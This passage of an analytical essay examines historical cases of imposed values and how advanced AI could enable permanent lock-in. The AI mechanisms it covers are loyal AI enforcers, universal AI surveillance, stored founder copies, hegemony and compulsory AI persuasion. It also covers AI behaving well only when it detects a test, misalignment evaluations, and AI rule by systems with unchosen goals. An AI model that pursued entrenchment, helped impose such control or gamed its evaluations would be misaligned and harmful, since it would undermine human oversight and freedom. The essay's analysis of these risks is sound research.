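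These differences have a large effect on the long-run odds. Suppose half of all regimes preserve their values with probability 0.99 at each succession and the other half with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that a randomly chosen regime's values survive forty successions is about 0.33, compared with 0.015 if every regime had the average probability. Almost all the survivors come from the more reliable half. When a regime's reliability is uncertain, long survival is therefore more likely than the average implies.

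Successive rulers also tend to resemble each other, because the old ruler or his party usually picks the new one. Jones and Olken allow for this in their model by letting one leader's quality correlate with the next leader's. A ruler who has kept the founder's values is more likely to choose an heir who will keep them too. But if each generation believes a little less than the last, the odds of choosing such an heir can get worse over time.

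Lost values can also come back, as Catholicism did under Mary I. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026) that China has become totalitarian again. He thinks the reformist leader Zhao Ziyang had a less than even chance in 1987 of moving the country further away from totalitarianism. If, at each succession, a value had a 10 per cent chance of being lost when in force and a 5 per cent chance of returning when lost, it would have about a one in three chance of being in force after forty successions.

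Some of a ruler's values can survive while others disappear. Deng kept party rule but dropped the communes, so whether Mao's values survived his death depends on which values one counts.

### Groups that gain from the new order

Successors usually kept a policy when an organised group would lose from its repeal. In England, the families who had bought monastic land stopped Mary from restoring it to the monks. Turkey's army and judges protected the civil code, and Japan's temples earned a regular income from the registration of households.

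Ruling parties can do the same for a whole system of government. Egorov and Sonin treat the Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China and Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party as organisations that distribute rewards and repress opponents, and discuss how such parties regularly replace their leaders. The Mexican party and its predecessors held power for 71 years, until 2000, and from 1934 a new president took over every six years. But the party protected its hold on power much better than the values of its revolutionary years. In the 1930s it broke up large estates and nationalised the oil industry. By the early 1990s it had stopped redistributing land and was selling state companies.

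The end of the Soviet Union is harder to reconcile with the idea that the people who benefit from a system keep it going. The Communist Party had nearly 20 million members, many of whom owed it their careers, yet very few fought for it in 1991. One plausible reason is that senior officials expected to do well from privatisation, as many did. If so, people who benefit from a system will defend it only while they have no equally good alternative.

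### Fit with earlier beliefs

Imposed values took hold more easily where they resembled what people already believed. Nazi schooling had its largest effects in towns that had voted for anti-Semitic parties. Iran's civil code survived the 1979 revolution partly because it had kept most of the Islamic rules on marriage and inheritance. King Amanullah's reforms in Afghanistan, by contrast, offended both clergy and tribes and soon provoked a revolt.

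East Germany is the clearest exception, because atheism took hold there even though almost everyone had belonged to a church. The general rule could still hold if East German Protestants had never been very attached to their church, and there is some evidence for this. But anyone can call a belief weak after people have abandoned it, so a fair test would need a measure of attachment from before the pressure began, which few of the cases have.

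West Germany is another exception, because democracy became popular there despite widespread sympathy for Nazism in the late 1940s. A poor fit with earlier beliefs seems to make new values harder, but not impossible, to impose, and to make their success depend more on what else the new order can offer.

### Rival models abroad

According to Caplan, as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped design Gorbachev's reforms, had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada.

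Tokugawa Japan, by contrast, kept almost all foreigners out. *AGI and Lock-in* repeats a well-known account in which isolated Japan almost completely suppressed guns, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Historians dispute how far Japan had given up guns, but it had fallen behind the Western powers and could not stop them from opening its ports. The ban on Christianity ended in 1873. The case fits Caplan's dilemma well, although Japan stayed isolated for more than two centuries before it became too weak to keep its ports closed.

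China since 1978 fits less well. Millions of Chinese people, including children of senior leaders, have studied abroad, and the party is still in power. Rapid growth may have made the comparison with other countries less discouraging than it was for Soviet officials. The effect also seems to depend on the kind of value. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but contact with a more religious society did not noticeably strengthen their churches.

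Foreign rivals can help an imposed order last, as fear of the Soviet Union did in Japan and West Germany. Caplan regards movement towards world government as the great political danger, because it would remove the rivals whose example demoralises a regime's leaders. But it would also remove the foreign enemy that often unites a regime's supporters. These cases cannot show which effect would be larger, because other states existed in every case.

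### Time in force

The different outcomes in Brandenburg and the Palatinate suggest that long-established churches were harder to replace than new ones. A church becomes harder to replace over time partly because people who remember the practice before it die, and their children can learn that practice only at second hand.

The number of years a regime spends imposing its values is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether they last. After seventy years of Soviet atheism, most Russians called themselves Orthodox, while the effect of twelve years of Nazi rule on opinion was still measurable half a century later. Soviet Russians still had an old identity that was easy to take up again, and the Nazis had concentrated on children. The contrast is smaller than it looks, though, because few Russians returned to church and most Germans schooled under the Nazis did not become committed anti-Semites.

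A policy may also last a long time because people have come to accept it or because powerful groups like it, in which case its age is a result of its success, not a cause of it. Cases where an accident determined how long the policy lasted are more informative. Mary's illness and the 1941 invasion of Iran each cut short a ruler's attempt to impose values for reasons unrelated to how well it was working, and neither attempt had converted the country as a whole. But these are only two cases, and both rulers had other problems.

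### How reliable the evidence is

The table has eighteen cases and six conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, so most never appear in it. The cases also influenced one another, and several entries are judgements that someone who knew the outcome could easily bend to fit it. The rating of Mary's support as "probably strong", for example, depends largely on accepting Eamon Duffy's view of her reign.

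Historians often disagree about causes even when the evidence is plentiful. Harris (2019), in *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?*, reports that Nick Beckstead, a researcher on the long-term future, asked historians what caused the industrial revolution and found no consensus on which factors were essential. They also disagreed drastically about how inevitable it was. Harris adds that majority opinion on the First World War has swung between blaming national leaders and blaming forces outside their control. The column on what ended each policy should therefore be read with caution.

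The table also probably leaves out successes that now look like ordinary tradition, such as the Roman emperor Theodosius I's ban on pagan worship in the 390s. Including them would raise the apparent survival rate. It might also change which conditions seem to matter, since most cases in the table come from periods with printing, and many from periods with mass schooling and foreign reporters.

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems, but they can overstate the strength of their evidence. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in income, religion and much else, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the historical event under study. The economist Morgan Kelly argues that many studies of persistence therefore count the same evidence several times. Suppose a study covers 300 towns that fall into thirty groups of ten nearly identical neighbours. It has only about thirty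 independent observations, so its margin of error should be roughly three times as wide. A result that looked overwhelming at four standard errors from zero would then be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, and could easily be due to chance.

Two maps that each vary smoothly can also line up by accident. In VoxEU's *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly raises the possibility that some famous results are only such accidents. In *Understanding Persistence*, he applied three basic checks to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. In his 2020 slides on the paper, he adds that he did not object to the historical scholarship, which he thought was good in most cases.

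*Persistence, randomization, and spatial noise* replaced the historical variable in twenty studies with artificial data that had the same geographical pattern but no meaning. The historical variable explained the present much better than the artificial data in only a few of the studies. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) later developed this method into a formal placebo test and added a second test that uses synthetic outcomes.

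Voth questions these criticisms. He accepts that some researchers credit the wrong cause or search through their data until something looks significant, but he concludes that persistence is real and would prefer researchers to study how it works and when it breaks down. His position and Kelly's are closer than they sound, because a field can contain many false results and still be right that some beliefs last for centuries. They disagree about how many of the published examples to believe, and Kelly's checks suggest doubting any single map-based result until someone has tested it against noise.

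Kelly's criticism applies much more to comparisons between places, such as the finding that Spanish towns with more Inquisition trials are poorer and less trusting today, than to the other evidence on imposed values. The research on Nazi schooling is safer because it compared people of different ages in the same towns. The Chinese textbook study is safer still on this point because it compared students from the same province. The evidence is therefore strongest for the effects of schooling on particular age groups within one lifetime, and weaker for effects lasting several centuries.

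## How AI could change those conditions

Imposed values usually ended when power passed to someone who did not share them, such as an heir, a foreign army or a reformer in the ruling party. Some also lapsed because police and officials stopped enforcing them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could prevent both, as does MacAskill. Between them they describe five ways this could happen: stored copies of an AI that holds the founder's values, AI systems in place of human enforcers, rulers who do not die, successors whose values are designed, and a dominant power with no rivals left.

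### Storing what the founder wanted

A ruler's written instructions leave later readers a good deal of freedom. After Mao's death, Deng's government dissolved the communes while keeping Mao Zedong Thought as official doctrine. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that nobody can work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about technologies they never imagined, because they recorded too little of their views. An AI system that had spent years questioning a founder about difficult cases could answer such questions long after the founder's death. An emulation, which is a detailed computer simulation of the founder's brain, could do the same if anyone learns to make one.

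MacAskill imagines a hegemon that gives an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, keeps copies of the system in many places, and reloads the original from time to time to check the versions in use. He compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Accidental damage to the copies is the easiest problem to solve. Suppose each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with five, about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies far apart prevents a local disaster from destroying them all.

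Learning is a harder problem, because an AI system that runs a country has to keep learning about it. If the system's values are spread through the same network as its knowledge, as they seem to be in people, new knowledge could change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose trusting the least experienced copies. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original, give each the facts in a different order, and look for disagreement. It would regularly reset systems doing routine work to a tested state, and put systems that needed long experience under less experienced supervisors. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop anyone from pursuing it, and a very cautious institution could halt philosophy and new technology altogether.

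These methods would make it harder to turn an institution against its founder's purpose, which is what happened to Atatürk's religious directorate. But a stored copy of the founder has influence only while those with power obey it. Somebody also has to choose which facts to give the fresh copies, and if the founder had conflicting wishes, the copies would give conflicting answers.

### Enforcers who cannot change sides

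Communist rule in East Germany became much weaker on the night the security forces in Leipzig did not act against protesters, and the Afghan republic ended when its army stopped fighting. A ruler whose soldiers, police and officials were all loyal AI systems would not face the risk of his forces failing to defend his rule. He also would not depend on inspectors like those in eighteenth-century Japan, who could have found the hidden Christians but had good reasons not to look.

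As an extreme case, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider one AI watcher for every person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, which no state could have afforded for its whole population. They expect the price to fall so far that universal surveillance would take only a small share of economic output. They also doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not yet control.

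Permanent enforcement would make much of the historical evidence less reassuring, because forbidden beliefs often reappeared once enforcement stopped. If it never stopped, a whole population could keep disagreeing in private, as Japan's hidden Christians did, without weakening the regime's control.

AI enforcers would help less with conduct that requires people's willing effort. Chinese officials could prevent births by force but have so far failed to raise the birth rate with payments. A ruler who wanted people to believe sincerely, or to want large families, would have to change their minds as well as punish disobedience.

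### Rulers who do not die

To show how AI could remove succession, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train an AI that closely imitated him. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Khrushchev would not have succeeded him and ended the mass terror.

A ruler's survival does not guarantee the survival of his values, however. Stalin reopened churches during the war, and Mao came to accept birth control. A ruler who lived for a thousand years would have many more occasions to change his mind. Copies of a ruler could also fall out with one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that each copy of a human mind might pursue its own happiness, and copies of Stalin, who had many of his closest colleagues shot, seem likely to turn on one another.

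MacAskill suggests that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith, and an extremist could make his loyalty to a party permanent. A ruler willing to give up the freedom to change his mind could ensure that he never abandoned his values.

### Designing the next generation

Parents have been one of the main obstacles to imposing values. They passed on Christianity in Japan, a German identity in Indiana and Ohio, and the attitudes of the old elite in China. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents or governments will probably be able to choose the preferences of biological children too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of him, without needing to monitor it.

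Designed successors would help a ruler impose his values only if he could take control of the design away from parents. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents pass on their own trait with probability *d*. If parents could design their children, *d* would rise to 1, and every group would reproduce its own values exactly. With equal birth rates, the mix of values would then stay the same forever, whatever the schools taught. That would be a kind of lock-in, but it would protect minorities from the ruler. Even if the ruler controlled the design, people already alive would keep their values.

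### A hegemon without rivals

Foreign armies ended Nazi and Khmer Rouge rule and Reza Shah's ban on the veil, and foreign pressure ended Japan's ban on Christianity. A global hegemon would face no such threat, and its subjects would have no richer or freer country to compare with their own. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI, could turn a small lead into such dominance. If the hegemon then reached technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered every important technology, no new invention would disrupt its rule.

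He does not think a hegemon is necessary. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty indefinitely, if each could verify what the other's systems were designed to do. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that each power could keep what it had, especially if they had settled different star systems.

A world without foreign enemies could still have struggles inside the ruling coalition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that, among threats of destruction, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because an attack on a highly centralised system could cause worldwide damage that a more divided world would escape.

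### From ten years to for ever

A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to make themselves secure for another 20 years, then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a ruling group could put off most of the cost and could begin the process before deciding which values to preserve.

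Suppose the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each period after that. The chance of surviving every period is then

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in each period, as in the earlier calculation for successions, the chance of survival would fall below 10 per cent after 22 periods and keep falling towards zero.

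A regime may be certain to fail eventually even if its risk of failure keeps falling. In the first example, the risks add up to 20 per cent (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …), so the chance of ever failing cannot be higher than that. If the risks fell more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the original 10 per cent and so on, their sum would grow without limit and the regime would eventually fail, although it would still have about a 47 per cent chance of surviving a thousand periods.

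MacAskill also makes each period twice as long as the one before, which greatly improves the ruler's chance of lasting. Seventeen such periods, starting with one of 10 years, cover more than a million years. Even with a constant 10 per cent risk in each period, the ruler would have about a one in six chance of lasting that long.

These results hold only if the ruler can keep reducing every kind of risk. If one cause of failure had a fixed probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 22,000, even if the ruler eliminated every other risk.

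The early part of the process has precedents, such as the AKP's gradual takeover of Turkey's courts and army. But entrenchment can also create new dangers for the ruler. Hitler removed everybody who might have restrained him, then started the war that destroyed his regime. MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to prevent such mistakes, but they could do so only if the ruler took their advice.

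### MacAskill's historical examples

MacAskill lists purges and persecutions as evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves, not that they succeed, which leaves the question of how many of the results lasted.

| Attempt | Aim | Outcome | Decisive factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusade against the Cathars, 1209–29 | End a heresy | Heresy gone by about 1350 | War, then a century of inquisition |
| Mary I, 1553–58 | Restore Catholicism | Reversed in 1559 | Protestant heir |
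| Elizabeth I, 1558–1603 | Protestant church | Still England's official church | Long reign, friendly heir |
| Hitler's purge, 1934 | Secure his own control | Lasted 11 years | Military defeat |
| Stalin's Great Terror, 1936–38 | Remove all rivals | Secure until he died in 1953, then policy changed | New leaders |
| Pol Pot, 1975–79 | Remake society, abolish religion | Under four years | Vietnamese invasion |

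Two of the six attempts had results that outlived the ruler by centuries. Death and succession or a foreign army ended the other four, and AI is supposed to remove those causes. To that extent, the failures support MacAskill's argument better than a simple count suggests.

The list is weaker evidence of how often rulers try to fix values for the distant future, because it leaves out rulers who never tried. Hitler and Stalin were also mainly protecting their own positions in the purges MacAskill cites, and a ruler who wants to survive the next few years may have no plan for the next million. MacAskill replies that self-interest would be enough to motivate such a plan if rulers expected to live that long.

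MacAskill's figure of about 200,000 Cathars killed is almost certainly wrong. Nobody counted the dead, and most of them were probably not Cathars. After the massacre at Béziers in 1209, the pope's representatives reported almost 20,000 dead, but the bishop's list of heretics in the town had only a little over 200 names. The largest known burnings of Cathars during the crusade each killed a few hundred people. The figure might be a guess at all deaths in twenty years of war, including soldiers and Catholic townspeople. Pope Innocent III, whom MacAskill credits with carrying out the crusade, died in 1216 with the heresy still widespread. Later inquisitors, who questioned villagers one by one, eliminated it.

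It took patient investigation of a small minority, not just mass killing, to end Catharism. AI could make that kind of investigation much cheaper.

### Whether the AI would stay loyal

All the plans for AI enforcers depend on the ruler being able to build AI systems with the values he wants and to tell that he has succeeded. Rulers have always had trouble telling conversion from outward compliance. A ruler would have the same trouble with an AI system that behaved well only when it predicted a test.

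Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers cannot yet solve this problem. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment (goals the developer did not intend) running through all of a model's behaviour. The report's stated limitations included the possibility that models had stronger hidden abilities, or recognised tests more often, than the company believed.

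METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and covered a single document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

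A ruler in 2026 would therefore take a serious risk by giving an army of such systems permanent control. The review gives no reason to think that verification will always be impossible, and it did not test whether a model's values drift over centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would face an easier problem than today's companies. It could settle for AI of roughly human ability, spend decades testing it, and ban competitors from using anything better. It could also accept values slightly different from its founders', since human heirs would probably differ more.

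That reply works only once the institution is already dominant. A government still racing for dominance would have the same reasons to hurry as the companies. Failure to control AI might not restore ordinary politics either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the likely alternative to controllable AI is rule by AI systems with goals nobody chose, and the values that last could then be those systems' rather than the ruler's.

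### Whether AI can change people's minds

If AI could change people's minds cheaply, a ruler would need less force. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others. This held even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did. Their advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, because coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

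*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in participants' opinions remained a month after they talked to an AI about British politics.

Covert persuasion in everyday use has had much less effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

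Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make people sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies have carried over to the real world.

A dictator, however, could make people sit through the argument. Governments have long done this to children in schools, and an AI tutor could hold the conversation every week and answer each pupil's doubts. The covert experiment is therefore reassuring about a company or party whose messages people can ignore, but much less so about a state with compulsory lessons. Neither result shows that AI could change a religion or a national identity, which people usually hold more firmly than a view on economic policy. Eight weeks with adults also do not show what ten years of such teaching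 would do to a child. Pupils might also learn to give the tutor the expected answers, and a ruler who relied on their conversations would have to work out which pupils believed what they said.

Even without a ruler, AI assistants could also slow changes in values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what they used to think. At each step, a person's values move partly towards the assistant's picture of those values and partly towards the values that suit current conditions, while the assistant updates its picture towards the person's values. People use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so the person and the assistant can both fall behind a changing world while the person continues to trust it.

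The model's basic equations also show the limits of this effect. Without social influence or random changes, and with *E* moving at a steady speed *v*, a person's values lag behind *E* by (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*). With *α* at 0.3 and *λ* at 0.05, the lag is seven times as large as it would be without an assistant. But the values still move as fast as conditions do, so this is a long delay rather than lock-in.

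A ruler could do more by replacing every assistant's picture of its user with his own values. If conditions stayed the same and *w* was 0.1, people's values would settle three-quarters of the way towards his. No experiment has measured *α*, but the weak effect of covert persuasion suggests that *α* may be small when people do not know anyone is trying to influence them.

### Whether a ruler would get that far

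Holden Karnofsky regards lock-in as one of the weak points in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he expects technology to reduce most sources of change, including death, generational turnover and natural disasters. He is less sure that it will reduce competition between societies, since governments with advanced AI could still attack one another. Competition might end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the powers divided up space by agreement, or if attack became too difficult.

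If competition continued, the future could still be unpleasantly predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings might take over most of the galaxy, whatever anyone had wanted to preserve. Karnofsky also thinks a third outcome is possible, in which people deliberately protect diversity and change. He is "far from confident" in this reasoning.

Rulers may also prefer to keep their options open. They may be afraid to build an institution they could not correct, and some people value novelty more than permanence. MacAskill and Karnofsky both reply that lock-in could happen even if only a few rulers wanted it. Karnofsky argues that a society that has avoided lock-in can still choose it later, while a few years under a government that wants it could make it permanent. This argument is persuasive only if lock-in is irreversible. A society could also use the same technology to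 prevent any other lock-in, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a good institution might be designed so that it could be changed only through voting and moral reflection.

Other critics doubt that the proposed technologies address the main causes of change. They argue that civilisation has never had much central control over its culture, and that values could keep shifting through imitation, selection and the slow decay of institutions even if every AI system followed its instructions. Attitudes to sex and smoking changed within decades with nobody in charge, which supports their argument. The usual reply is that a ruler with loyal AI enforcers could ignore what the public came to think. Those enforcers would protect the regime from its subjects, but the values of the ruler and his closest allies could still change with the culture unless they had cut themselves off from it or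 made their own minds resistant to change.

Decay is a more serious threat to a regime that has competitors. Tokugawa Japan, for example, fell too far behind other countries to keep them out. A global hegemon could stagnate just as badly, but it would have no rivals to take advantage of its weakness. Whether one power can dominate the world therefore matters more than whether it could preserve its values afterward.

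Estimates of the overall risk differ widely, partly because they concern different outcomes. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. It roughly estimates that a dictator who has the technology and tries to entrench himself has only a 5 per cent chance of success, because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have extremely long-lasting effects, but he includes liberal constitutions, treaties and the division of space among many owners, none of which needs a single ruler.
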